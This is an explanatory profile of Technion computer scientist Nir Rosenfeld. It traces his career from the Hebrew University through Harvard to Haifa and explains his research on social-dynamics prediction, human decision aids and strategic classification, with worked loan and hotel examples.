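# Nir Rosenfeld: career and research from the Hebrew University and Harvard to the Technion

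## Degrees, posts, collaborators and students

Nir Rosenfeld is a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. On his web page, he describes his subject as the intersection of machine learning and human behaviour. This includes predicting behaviour and social dynamics, building tools that help people decide, classifying people who adapt to the classifier, and "welfare-centric machine learning", which aims to make predictions benefit people, not only to make them accurate. The Technion's centre for artificial intelligence lists three of his projects on similar topics: how a recommendation platform changes its users' behaviour over time, how to present a problem so that a person makes a better decision, and how to classify people who will act to improve their own result.

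A loan decision illustrates the basic terms. A bank has records of past borrowers' income, existing debt and years in their current job. These facts are the *features*. The bank also knows whether each borrower repaid, and that outcome is the *label*. A learning algorithm searches the records for a rule, called a *classifier*, that predicts labels from features. The bank then applies the classifier to new applicants, whose labels it doesn't know yet, and approves those predicted to repay. If the labels of 1,000 new applicants later became known and the classifier had predicted 870 of them correctly, its *accuracy* would be 87%.

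*Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) uses the usual notation for classification. It represents each person by a list of numbers x and a label y, which is either +1 or −1. The classifier h turns x into a prediction h(x), and its accuracy is the probability that h(x) = y for a person drawn at random from the population. In supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples, the usual goal is to maximize accuracy.

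Applicants want the loan, so someone who knows that the rule counts open credit cards against an applicant may close a few before applying. This account leaves that out because it treats applicants as fixed rows in a table. The 87% accuracy figure also stays the same whichever 130 applicants are misjudged, even if a mistake hurts some of them much more than others. Much of Rosenfeld's work at the Technion starts from one of these two problems. He took them up only after a doctorate and a postdoc on other questions about people and data.

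### Jerusalem

Rosenfeld took all his degrees at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem: a bachelor's in computer science and psychology, then a master's and a doctorate in computer science. In 2017 he and four co-authors published *We look like our names*, an article on name stereotypes and facial appearance, in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. It is the only paper on his list from a psychology journal.

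The Hebrew University lists Rosenfeld's graduation year as 2018 and his thesis title as *Machine Learning: Of, By, and For Social Dynamics*. In April 2018 he spoke at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS). The CRCS announcement, *Machine Learning and Social Dynamics*, divides his work into three themes that seem to match the prepositions in the thesis title: predicting the outcome of social processes, borrowing from such processes to design algorithms, and supporting people who make decisions inside them.

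Sources differ slightly on who supervised the thesis. The university's record lists Aviv Zohar and Amir Globerson, while Rosenfeld's own page and the biography that CRCS printed with the 2018 talk list only Globerson. That biography links to a home page for Globerson at Tel Aviv University, so Zohar may have been listed because a student whose adviser works at another university may need a second supervisor on the home faculty. This is a guess, but it fits Rosenfeld's publication list, which has five papers with Globerson between 2014 and 2018 and none with Zohar.

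He also did a long research internship at Microsoft's laboratory in Israel, where he worked with Elad Yom-Tov and Yishay Mansour. The three published two papers together. The first, from 2017, combines a large historical record with a small randomized trial to estimate what would have happened under a different course of action. The second, from 2018, is about predicting a range of values instead of a single one. Based on these dates, he probably did the internship during his doctorate.

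### Harvard

Rosenfeld was at Harvard before his graduation year. The directory entry *Nir Rosenfeld* (Fee, 2017), last updated on 21 July 2017, already lists him as a CRCS postdoctoral fellow. He is not among the nine fellows in CRCS's *Year in Review* for the previous academic year, so he probably started that summer. He stayed for about three years.

CRCS aims to bring computer scientists together with scholars from other fields on work in the public interest. Its postdocs shared one open office. The 2016–17 group came from six countries and had experience in fields from statistics to transportation engineering and healthcare informatics. Several members worked on game theory or on incentives in machine learning, so Rosenfeld's interests would have fit in. He later held a second fellowship, from the Harvard Data Science Initiative (HDSI). It seems to have come after April 2018, since the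 biography for his talk that month mentions only CRCS.

David Parkes and Yaron Singer advised him, and he belonged to Parkes's EconCS research group, which combines economics and computer science. By the spring of 2018, according to the CRCS announcement, he had "lately" become interested in ways of incorporating humans into the learning process itself, whereas his thesis had mostly treated social behaviour as something to predict or imitate.

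On 22 December 2019, while still a postdoc, Rosenfeld gave a lecture at the Technion. Its abstract, the Technion's *Behavioral Machine Learning* (2019), argues that learning systems shape more and more decisions by and about people, yet their designers use methods that abstract the people away. He presented two projects in response, one on predicting human choices and one on helping people make them. The Technion's *Dr. Nir Rosenfeld Joins CS* (2020), a notice dated 14 June, announces that he has joined the computer science faculty and describes his research with the title of that lecture.

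### The Technion and the main collaborators

In May 2026 Rosenfeld's own page gave his rank as assistant professor and listed 36 papers. The word "strategic" appears in none of the titles before 2021 and in 14 of the 25 from 2021 on, counting two undated preprints. Titles are a crude measure of subject, but the change coincides with his move to Haifa.

His co-authors changed as well, and their joint papers with him and their other work show roughly what each contributed. Globerson's contribution was machine learning itself. Their first joint paper, in 2014, is about training models whose output is a structure with many linked parts, and its subject is not particularly social. Social topics came in with the 2016 papers, on processes that spread through a network like an infection and on choosing tags for online content.

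Parkes came from the economic side. His interests, as listed by CRCS, include market design, preference modelling, bounded rationality and mechanism design, the study of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested participants to a good overall result. He and Rosenfeld wrote four papers. The three from 2020 and 2021 deal with rumours on Twitter and with learning systems that support decisions. The fourth, published in 2024, long after Rosenfeld had left Harvard, is about relieving congestion in marketplaces, where too many buyers go after the same items. Rosenfeld's recent work without Parkes also draws on mechanism design. The auction that Sadi and colleagues propose relies on Myerson's lemma, a classic result of that field from 1981.

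Singer works on algorithms and mechanisms for systems that run on social interactions. His two papers with Rosenfeld both involve sets of items. The 2018 paper is about how an algorithm can pick a good set when it can learn the value of a set only from examples. The 2020 paper is about predicting what a person will choose when the choice depends on which alternatives are on offer. Globerson is also a co-author of the 2018 paper, the only one that Rosenfeld wrote with both his doctoral adviser and a postdoctoral adviser.

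Rosenfeld's closest senior collaborator at the Technion has been Inbal Talgam-Cohen, of the same faculty. She studies algorithmic contracts, where a contract is a payment scheme that gives someone a reason to do a job well when the payer can judge only the result. The first two of her three papers with Rosenfeld, from 2021 and 2022, concern people and systems that have only part of the relevant information about each other. In the third, *Delegated Classification* (2023), which is closest to her speciality, one party pays another to train a classifier.

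Haifeng Xu is a more recent collaborator, with a single preprint written with Rosenfeld alone, *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*. The preprint sets out a research programme more than it reports a result. Sadi and colleagues cite an earlier text by the two, from 2025, for the idea that welfare economics gives a natural way to build people's own aims into what a system learns.

### Students and teaching

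Eden Saig is the only doctoral graduate on record as having been supervised by Rosenfeld. Saig began the doctorate in 2022, after five years as a research scientist in Facebook's Core Data Science group and a master's degree at the Technion under Eli Ben-Sasson. His CV from his student years gives the thesis title as *Machine Learning in the Presence of People – Dynamics and Incentives*. He and Rosenfeld have written four papers together, on subjects ranging from breaks for users of online platforms to the accuracy auction. On his home page, Saig describes the aim of his research as "socially-favorable learning algorithms", which is close to Rosenfeld's present position. By August 2026 he had finished the doctorate and was a postdoc at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The Technion announced his Zuckerman Fellowship, which supports postdoctoral research in the United States,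 in *Warm Congratulations to Dr. Eden Saig on Receiving the Prestigious Zuckerman Fellowship* (2026).

The Technion's register *PhD and MSc Theses* lists Rosenfeld as supervisor of three master's theses. All are on strategic classification, the study of classifiers that people try to satisfy by changing their features. Sagi Levanon graduated in 2022 with *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. In 2023, Itay Eilat graduated with *Strategic Classification with Inter-Dependent Strategic Responses* and Guy Horowitz with *Causal Strategic Classification*. Levanon and Horowitz each also wrote a paper with Rosenfeld for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, and these papers share all or the main part of their titles with the theses.

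Rosenfeld was supervising two more master's students in 2026. Bana Sadi, first author of the accuracy-auction paper, was one of two winners of a state scholarship, according to the Technion's *Warm Congratulations to Amit Vaisman and Bana Sadi* (2026), a notice of 25 January that names Rosenfeld as her supervisor. Sujud Abu Atta studies how users' psychological state relates to their behaviour in recommender systems. Omri Ben-Eliezer and Rosenfeld supervise her jointly, according to the Technion's *Warm congratulations to Sujud Abu Atta* (2026), from March.

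He is "Dr. Nir Rosenfeld" in both of these notices but "Prof. Nir Rosenfeld" in the August notice about his former student Saig's fellowship. The change is weak evidence of a promotion, because "Prof." is a common courtesy for academics of any grade and the August notice doesn't include his rank. The last rank that he or the Technion has stated is assistant professor.

His co-authors probably include more students than these six. Since 2021 he has published ten two-author papers with his name second. Saig, Levanon, Eilat and Horowitz wrote six of them with him, and Elan Rosenfeld, Ohad Einav, Ivri Hikri and Benyamin Trachtenberg wrote the other four. Students often publish two-author papers with their professor listed second, but such a paper can just as well come from a collaboration between universities, so this report counts these four people only as co-authors. It also counts Vineet Nair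 and Ganesh Ghalme, who worked on the 2021 and 2022 papers with Talgam-Cohen, only as co-authors.

Rosenfeld has taught three courses at the Technion. He has taught Introduction to Machine Learning in the spring since 2021. Machine Learning and Human Behavior, a winter course that ran from 2021 to 2025, is much closer to his research. Saig, the group's first doctoral student, was the teaching assistant in charge of it for several years and lists it as a graduate course on advanced topics. The third course is a spring seminar on failure modes in machine learning, which has run since 2022.

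## Predicting behaviour and supporting decisions: the doctoral and Harvard work

### The thesis

Rosenfeld's 2018 thesis, *Machine Learning: Of, By, and For Social Dynamics*, is about processes in which people influence one another, such as the spread of news. The three prepositions in the title seem to refer to three themes, and he had published on all of them by the time he graduated.

The "for" work, on supporting decisions, is a tool that helps people who post items on a sharing site choose the tags that will bring the most visitors. There are far too many combinations to try them all, but extra tags never reduce traffic, and each one adds less as the set grows. An algorithm can therefore build a good set by adding the most useful remaining tag at each step, according to the CRCS abstract.

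In *Discriminative Learning of Infection Models*, Rosenfeld, Nitzan and Globerson (2016) predict how far something will spread through a network. The usual approach fits a simple contagion model to past data and then uses it to make predictions. They instead train a classifier on the outputs of contagion models, so that training aims directly at correct predictions. Their method did better than strong rival methods on data from both Digg, a news-sharing site, and Polly, a telephone service that spread by word of mouth in communities with low literacy.

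The companion paper, *Semi-Supervised Learning with Competitive Infection Models* (Rosenfeld and Globerson, 2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018, turns contagion into a learning algorithm. The task is to label all the points in a network when only a few labels are known. For example, the points could be scientific papers joined by citations, with each paper's field as its label.

A standard method, label propagation, repeatedly sets each unlabelled point to the average of its neighbours. This can fail in a network of tight communities with few links between them. When known labels are rare, most points end up with nearly the same uninformative mixture. Rosenfeld and Globerson replace the averaging with an infection:

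1. Each labelled point starts out infected with its own label.
2. An infected point gets one chance to infect each neighbour it links to, and succeeds with a set probability. The infection arrives after a random delay.
3. A point keeps the first label that reaches it and then tries to pass that label on.
4. The algorithm repeats the whole process, 1,000 times in the experiments. The predicted probability of a label is the share of runs in which the point ended up with it.

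Suppose each infection takes one time step. An unlabelled paper has a direct link from a biology paper, which works with probability 0.5. A physics paper can reach it only through an intermediate paper, over two links that each work with probability 0.8. If the direct link works, the biology label arrives first, which happens in 50% of runs. The paper gets the physics label if the biology link fails and both physics links work, which happens in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32% of runs. In the other 18%, no label arrives. The prediction is biology, and the 18% measures doubt, which can help decide which papers a person should label at the start.

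The algorithm can draw at random which links work and how long each one takes, and treat those delays as distances, without simulating the infection step by step. One pass of a standard shortest-path algorithm then gives every point in the network the label of its nearest labelled point. Rosenfeld and Globerson also proved that the resulting predictions minimize a sum of squares much like the one label propagation minimizes. Each weight in their sum is the probability that one point infects another, which depends on the whole network and on where the known labels are, whereas label propagation takes its weights as input, usually the similarity of two points.

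With labels for 1% of the points, the method was the most accurate on three of five networks where each point has a single label and no other features. On the citation network CoRA, it scored 59%, against 41% for label propagation and 53% for a plain shortest-path rule. Rival methods did better on the other two networks, by at most four percentage points. This fits the paper's premise that different networks may need different ways of spreading information.

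Generalizing from this work in a March 2017 talk, whose abstract accompanies Microsoft Research's *Discriminative Learning of Social Dynamics*, Rosenfeld argued that social phenomena stay hard to predict even with plenty of data, so a learning method needs some social or behavioural theory built in. The psychology paper from the same year, *We look like our names* (Zwebner, Sellier and colleagues, 2017), used prediction to test such a theory. It found that people could pick a stranger's true name from a short list more often than chance. PsyPost (2017) reports that a computer trained on more than 94,000 faces was right 54 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

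### Choices that depend on the alternatives

At Harvard he continued to predict social processes for a while. In *A Kernel of Truth*, Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes (2020) predicted whether rumours on Twitter were true from the branching pattern of retweets, without the text, the timing or the users' names. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines how many of the true rumours a classifier finds with how often it is right when it calls one true. The pattern alone gave a score of 0.27, compared with 0.16 with no information, and adding rough counts of how many accounts each user followed raised it to 0.77.

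In the first of his larger Harvard projects, Rosenfeld moved from studying crowds to predicting what a single person will choose from a list. A common method gives each item a fixed score and assumes that people tend to pick the item with the highest one. This implies what economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the other items on offer can't affect how likely someone is to choose A over B, but real choices regularly break this rule.

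Suppose three hotels each get points for cheapness and comfort. Hotel A is basic, B is in the middle and C is luxurious. A always beats B on total points, by 14 to 13. But people might instead judge each quality against the midpoint of the range on offer, so that falling short of it counts twice as much as exceeding it.

| Hotel | Cheapness | Comfort | Value when only A and B are on offer | Value when C is added |
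|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 6 | 7 | −2.5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 12 | – | −6 |

With two hotels, the midpoints are 8 for cheapness and 5.5 for comfort. A gains 2 on cheapness and loses 2 × 1.5 on comfort, for a total of −1, which beats B. Adding C moves the midpoints to 5 and 8. A now loses 8 points on comfort, while B is close to the midpoint on both qualities, so B beats A even though nobody chooses C.

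Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, built a model that includes rules like this one as special cases. It gives each item several scores, compares them with a reference point that depends on the whole set, and adds up the results using weights that also depend on the set. Small neural networks, trained on recorded choices, compute the reference point and the weights. The three proved that, with enough sufficiently flexible scores, such a model can reproduce any pattern of choice. They kept the form that behavioural theory suggests, including the heavier penalty for falling short, because a model free to fit anything needs far more data. Rosenfeld had argued for this approach in 2017.

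They tested the model on clicks from three online services, with sets of up to 10 or 12 options and 10,000 examples in each trial. They reported how often the model's first guess was the item the user clicked.

| Data | Set-dependent model | Best rival | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (Amadeus) | 45.4% | 40.4% | 25.2% |
| Hotels (Expedia) | 31.5% | 31.3% | 14.1% |
| News (Outbrain) | 38.0% | 37.7% | 22.2% |

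The gain is clear for flights. For hotels and news, it is no larger than the standard errors, and the best competing method in both cases satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Context effects may be real in all three settings, but modelling them made a practical difference only for flights.

### Displays trained on people's decisions

In the second project, people use the system's output rather than produce data. Decision aids usually show a prediction and perhaps an explanation of it. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, published at ICML in 2021, that this reduces people to checking a machine's work. Their system instead learns how to display a case so that people decide well, without recommending a decision.

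Training a neural network normally means calculating how a small change to its settings would affect the final error. Here a human decision comes between the display and the error, and there is no known formula for that decision. Hilgard and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the people. They show participants the current displays, record their decisions and fit the imitator to them. They then adjust the displays until the imitator's decisions improve, and test the new displays on real participants. The imitator only has to be accurate for displays close to the current ones, so they refit it to new human decisions in every round.

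The simplest test used clouds of 40 points in three dimensions that look like an X or an O from one angle and like noise from most others. Twelve computer science students classified flat pictures of these clouds while the system adjusted the viewing angle between rounds. Their average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, although they never saw a prediction or learned whether they were right. From some angles a classifier was fully accurate but people could not make out anything, so a picture that works for a machine may be useless to a person.

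In a larger test, online workers made about 6,000 decisions about real loans from the company Lending Club. Next to each loan's details, they saw a realistic face with a varying expression, which represented an algorithmic assistant, not the applicant. The system learned through training which expression to show with each loan. Participants were 57.5% accurate without advice and 69% accurate with the face after six rounds. Accuracy was also almost exactly 69% when they saw the predicted probability of repayment instead of the face. The machine alone was 73% accurate.

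Hilgard and colleagues wanted to know whether people would still think for themselves, not whether untrained workers could beat a plain prediction. There is some evidence that people did think for themselves. Of those who saw the face, 83% said they had relied on the loan data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw a number. These are self-reports, so they are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures.

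The strongest case for the method comes from a simulation of doctors who have information the model lacks. A patient's risk depends on diabetes, heart disease and how long the patient waited before coming to hospital, and only the doctor knows the wait. An ordinary model gives weight to race and income because they correlate with the wait in the simulated data. A doctor who adds the wait to the model's score therefore counts it twice, and accuracy falls to 67%, from 89% for the model alone. Training the model to account for this adjustment raises accuracy to 100%. The simulated doctors are formulas that the researchers wrote, so the result shows that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

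### Anticipating what users do next

The loan officers and doctors in that project judge cases that stay as they are, but in the third project, users treat a model's predictions as advice about what to change. For example, a model of heart risk might link alcohol with lower risk, and a doctor might then suggest a daily glass of red wine, even though experiments don't support that advice. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues (2020) train models to be both accurate and safe to use as this kind of advice.

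They start with an explicit assumption about behaviour. A user with features x moves to new features x′, where

x′ = x + η Γ(∇f(x)).

Here f is the model and ∇f(x) is the direction in which its prediction rises fastest. Γ removes features that the user can't change, such as age, and η sets the size of the step. Higher outcomes y are better. Training then minimizes

Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ Σ max(0, yᵢ − ℓᵢ).

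The first sum is the ordinary prediction error. The second, which gives *lookahead regularization* its name, is a penalty for risky advice, weighted by λ. Here ℓᵢ is the lower end of an interval that should contain, with a chosen probability, user i's true outcome after the move. If a wine has quality 2.0 and the interval after the change runs from 1.7 to 2.6, the penalty is 0.3. If it runs from 2.1 to 2.4, the penalty is zero, even though the interval's upper end is lower.

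Users may move to places where the data contain few examples, so a separate model estimates the intervals. Its training gives more weight to past examples that resemble the moved users. If f itself estimated the new outcomes, training could lower the penalty by making f's predictions too optimistic where there are no data to check them against. The algorithm alternates between updating f, the weights and the intervals, because changing f changes where users go.

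One test used a data set of wines with 13 features, only some of which the producer could change. Following the most accurate ordinary model improved about 40% of the wines but made the average wine worse. Adding the penalty raised the share that improved to 100%, with little or no loss of accuracy. When the producer could change every feature, improving the advice reduced accuracy somewhat. A test on diabetes progression, where body mass index and a blood measure could be changed, also gave better outcomes at similar accuracy.

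Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated the new outcomes from a more flexible model fitted to the full data, without altering any wine or treating any patient. The method also assumes that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same when people act, which is false if a hidden cause affects both. It is impossible to tell from the data whether this assumption holds, and the researchers warn that the method could make outcomes worse where it doesn't.

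### The turn towards strategic behaviour

In his Technion lecture of December 2019, Rosenfeld presented two projects, the choice model and the trained displays, as remedies for methods in which "human actors are abstracted away". Both take people into account, but neither covers the applicant who closes a few credit cards before asking for a loan, as the lookahead paper of June 2020 does. According to Rosenfeld's publication list, his first two papers with "strategic classification" in the title followed in 2021.

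The lookahead paper looks like the link between them. It includes a formula for users' reactions in the training objective, and gives the example of bank customers who care only about their predicted score. It also discusses strategic classification by name and cites earlier work by Talgam-Cohen, who went on to co-write one of the 2021 papers with Rosenfeld.

But it solves a different problem from strategic classification, where a central concern is that people's reactions make the model less accurate. The paper measures accuracy on people as they were before they reacted, so their reactions cannot lower it. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw this contrast themselves and describe their own setting as a "snapshot at a point in time". Users in the paper also take a preset kind of step without weighing its benefit against its cost, although the method could include costs, according to a footnote.

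Rosenfeld had addressed manipulation slightly earlier, in the rumour paper of February 2020. He and his colleagues ignored the text of tweets partly because people who spread falsehoods can reword it, whereas faking a whole pattern of retweets would take many accounts. They chose inputs that are hard to fake and did not try to predict what manipulators would do.

Neither the lecture abstract nor these papers give a reason for the later shift, so any account of Rosenfeld's motives is an inference. The most likely explanation is that he took the technique from the lookahead paper, which trains a model against a formula for how users react, and that the move to Haifa gave him the occasion to change direction. None of his co-authors on the lookahead paper co-wrote either of the 2021 papers.

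## Learning when people respond to the classifier

Since 2021, much of Rosenfeld's work has dealt with strategic classification, a problem others had already defined. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) credit the problem to Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer (2011) and to Moritz Hardt and three co-authors (2016). They use Hardt's version, as most recent work does.

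### The model and an example

The model is a game with two moves. The system first publishes a classifier h, where h(x) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Each user then decides whether to change features x into some other x′, which costs c(x, x′). The best response is the x′ that maximizes

h(x′) − c(x, x′).

The goal is to learn a classifier h that is accurate after everyone has changed their features in response to it. These changes don't affect the true label, so an applicant who closes a few credit cards looks more creditworthy but is no more likely to repay.

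Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, and those who start at 60 or more will repay while the rest will default. Approval is worth 1 and each extra point costs 0.1, so an applicant will pay for at most 10 points. If the bank sets the bar at 60, everyone who starts at 50 or more gets approved, including people from 50 to 59 who will default. If it raises the bar to 70, only those who start at 60 or more will reach it, so the bank approves exactly the people who will repay.

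Accuracy is perfect again, but applicants who start between 60 and 69 pay to get a loan they already deserved. The applicant at 65 pays 0.5, and the one at 60 pays the full value of the loan. Researchers call the average cost that deserving users must pay for approval *social burden*.

Raising the threshold also works with many features if the classifier is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the features with the threshold, and if the cost is the distance moved. In principle, a system that knows the costs then loses no accuracy. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld write in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) that this takes the "sting" out of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Most of the group's papers drop one of the assumptions behind this result. Nir Rosenfeld also presented the field in a tutorial at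 ICML in 2024 and a seminar in February 2025, both about learning from data that "behaves".

### Training through the response

With a single score, the bank can work out the right bar by hand. With many features, it has to choose all the weights together, and every choice changes where people move. Levanon and Rosenfeld put the response inside the training objective and minimize

Σ loss(h(Δₕ(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

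where Δₕ(x) is the best response to h of a user with features x. The usual way of training, by small changes to the weights, fails here because a user either jumps to the boundary or stays put. They therefore replace the yes-or-no prediction in the user's calculation with a smooth curve, and compute each response with an optimization routine that also gives its rate of change as the weights change.

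They tested the method on real data sets with simulated responses. On social network accounts, some belonging to spammers, a standard classifier was 81% accurate when users did not respond and about 54% when they did. Guessing would give 50%. The algorithm from Hardt's 2016 paper, which requires a simpler kind of cost, was about 69% accurate when the true costs were close to that kind, and its accuracy fell to 50% as they moved away from it. Their method, which trains through the response, was about 80% accurate over most of the range.

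Levanon and Rosenfeld also added terms to the objective that favour users. One raises their average utility, one lowers social burden, and one increases *recourse*, the ability of a refused applicant to reverse the decision with reasonable effort. On credit-card data, each term, given a small weight, improved the outcome for users with little or no loss of accuracy. This is possible because several classifiers can be almost equally accurate but leave users much better or worse off.

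The method was published without a guarantee that it finds a good classifier. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves a related guarantee for systems that draw a classifier at random for each user. With more training data, their error approaches the best possible at the same rate as in ordinary learning. The proof assumes that the system finds the exact minimum of the objective, whereas the 2021 algorithm approximates it.

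A year later, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, found a problem with a standard training criterion. Many algorithms prefer a boundary with a wide *margin*, the distance to the nearest data point, because such boundaries tend to work well on new data. But strategic users stop exactly at the boundary, since going further costs more. The margin is then zero for every classifier that makes anyone move, so it can't help to choose between them. Their *strategic hinge loss* measures distance from where people started and shifts the boundary by the furthest they would go:

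max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b + 2‖w‖)).

Here w is the vector of weights, ‖w‖ is its length, and b sets the threshold. Predictions and labels are −1 or +1 in this version, so a user gains 2 from approval and will move a distance of up to 2 to get it.

The 2022 paper also covers users who want something other than approval. People using a recommender system, for example, want correct predictions, which are also the system's goal. This agreement is what the title means by "aligned incentives". Formally, incentives align if some classifier is at least as accurate after people respond as the best classifier is when nobody responds. The system then benefits from explaining its classifier clearly, so that users' changes help as much as possible.

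One of the paper's theorems bounds the error on new people in terms of the loss on the training data. According to Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, this bound contained an error for costs measured as ordinary distance. Their 2024 paper corrects the bound and extends it to other costs. They continued to use the strategic hinge loss, so the error affected the guarantee but not the method.

### What users know

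So far, users have known the classifier exactly. Real lenders often keep their rules secret, and applicants try to work them out from what happened to other people. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that trains a classifier f to withstand gaming but doesn't publish it. Users respond to their own estimate f̂. The *price of opacity* is the error this adds:

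err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

In the loan example, suppose the true bar is 70 but applicants believe it is 69. Everyone who starts between 59 and 69 ends up at 69, and the bank refuses them all, including every deserving applicant from 60 to 69. This happens even though the two rules disagree about only one score. Overestimating the bar does less harm. If applicants believe it is 71, those who start between 61 and 70 raise their scores one point more than they need to and get the loan. The only deserving applicants who give up are those at 60.

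Secrecy can also correct mistakes, by keeping out someone who would have gamed the public rule, but it can't correct more mistakes than the public rule makes. Ghalme and colleagues use this limit to prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people whose outcome changes under secrecy is more than twice the public rule's error rate.

They also ran simulations on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, using the site's own risk scores as labels. Each simulated user learned the rule from a sample of other applicants. The price of opacity was about nine percentage points for small samples and about four when each user saw 4,096 cases. When users had little information, roughly half of the deserving applicants whom the public rule would have approved were refused. Ghalme and colleagues also had users learn from their contacts in Prosper's social network. One user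 qualified from the start, but because nearly all her contacts had been refused, she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan.

The firm in Ghalme's paper doesn't know what its users believe, whereas in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the system chooses what to tell them. It announces a set of possible classifiers, which must include the real one, and a regulator limits the set. Users are cautious and change their features only if a change that would pass every classifier in the set is worth the effort. Suppose a firm says that its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms. A candidate who is good at only one must prepare for the other or risk failing, while a candidate who is good at both needs no extra preparation.

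Ambiguity about only the threshold has limited use. If the bank's real threshold is 60 and it announces only that the threshold is between 60 and 70, cautious applicants aim for 70. The bank approves the same people as it would with a public threshold of 70, and applicants who score from 60 to 69 pay to raise their scores even though they already qualified. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that this kind of ambiguity is equivalent to making changes more expensive.

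Ambiguity about the weights can do more, because a user who moves has to satisfy several linear rules at once. Together they can define a region with corners, which no single linear rule can. On synthetic data designed to show this, accuracy after users responded was 88.4% with one public classifier, 94.5% with a set of two and 99.2% with a set of three.

In a test on employment records from Alabama, with simulated responses, accuracy rose as the regulator allowed more ambiguity and then levelled off, and the system stopped using the full allowance. When Hikri and Rosenfeld trained a classifier for full disclosure and added ambiguity afterwards, accuracy quickly fell to 50%. The results depend on users being cautious. Someone willing to gamble on the easier interview would behave differently, and the system would need information about how people judge the odds.

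### What changes cost

The bank also needs to know how hard it is for applicants to raise their scores. If they can gain 10 points but the bank expects only 5, it sets the bar at 65 and lets in people who start at 55. If it expects 20, it sets the bar at 80 and shuts out deserving applicants who start between 60 and 69, because they can't gain enough points to reach it.

Earlier work on unknown costs mostly let the system learn by deploying one classifier after another. Elan Rosenfeld, then at Carnegie Mellon University, and Nir Rosenfeld consider cases with only one attempt, such as a public policy where even one bad round would do harm. They prove that for any two different costs of the kind they study, however similar, there is a population on which a classifier that is perfect under one cost can do no better than chance under the other. That population is a worst case, but they also find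 large losses when two groups have ordinary bell-shaped distributions, especially with many features, because when a change costs people little, a small error in estimating that cost leads to a large error in predicting how far they will go.

Their remedy is to choose a set of plausible costs and minimize the worst error over the whole set. If applicants can raise their scores by somewhere between 8 and 12 points, a bar of 70 lets in people from 62 up at the low end and from 58 up at the high end, so the effective cutoff is always within two points of 60. For the general problem, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give two algorithms and prove that both approach the best worst-case value of the strategic hinge loss, with a small added penalty. The main results are theorems and do not depend on any data set.

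In both approaches, costs exist before the classifier does. Sommer, Hikri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets*, argue that the classifier can create them. When universities give weight to a test, for instance, they create demand for preparation courses, and the sellers set a price. In the model, each feature has one seller with no production costs, and each user has a budget. Users buy whichever feature adds the most to their score per unit of money, so a seller who charges more than the others for the same gain sells nothing. Sommer and colleagues assume that sellers avoid a price war, and show that prices are then proportional to the classifier's weights.

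The overall price level is the one that brings in the most revenue. Suppose three refused applicants need 2, 4 and 5 more points, and each has a budget of 1.

| Price per point | Applicants who can buy | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | The one who needs 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | Those who need 2 and 4 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | All three | 2.20 |

The sellers choose a price of 0.20 and all three applicants get in. If the bank raises its threshold by 10 points, the applicants need 12, 14 and 15 points. The best price falls to about 0.067, revenue is 2.73, and all three get in again. Raising the threshold worked perfectly when costs were fixed, but here it keeps no one out. In a larger simulation with equal budgets, no threshold gave more than 55% accuracy, although a simple threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly if nobody had moved.

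This changes when budgets are unequal, because sellers may earn more from a high price that only richer users can pay. If the deserving users are richer, that price keeps the others out. Sommer and colleagues built an extreme case in which one feature separates the groups perfectly, a second is pure noise, and deserving users have five times the budget of the rest. Once the market formed, the best classifier using only the informative feature was 29% accurate, while one using only the noise was 96% accurate. The second classifier did better because it was in effect selecting people by wealth.

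They also tested their training method on census-type records with a simulated market, using recorded capital gains as budgets. When the largest budget was at least 16 times the smallest, their method did better than one that treats prices as fixed. When the gap was smaller, it did worse. The extreme case shows that a system trained only for accuracy can favour the rich even if its decisions don't use their budgets as an input. How often this would happen depends on how closely real markets for test preparation or credit repair resemble the model.

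### Beyond linear classifiers

With a linear classifier and distance as the cost function, everyone who moves goes in the same direction, so the system can undo the effect by shifting the boundary. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, show that this no longer holds when the boundary is curved. Users can then reach the approved region from several directions, and everyone within reach of it is approved.

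Suppose a person at 5 on some scale deserves approval, people at 4 and 6 do not, and each can move by up to 2 points in either direction. To approve the person at 5, the classifier must approve some point between 3 and 7. If that point is at 5 or above, the person at 6 can reach it too, and if it is below 5, the person at 4 can. The classifier therefore can't approve the person at 5 without wrongly approving at least one of the others. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld use this pattern to construct populations that a flexible classifier could label perfectly if nobody moved. Once people respond, no classifier can do better on these populations than always predicting the more common label.

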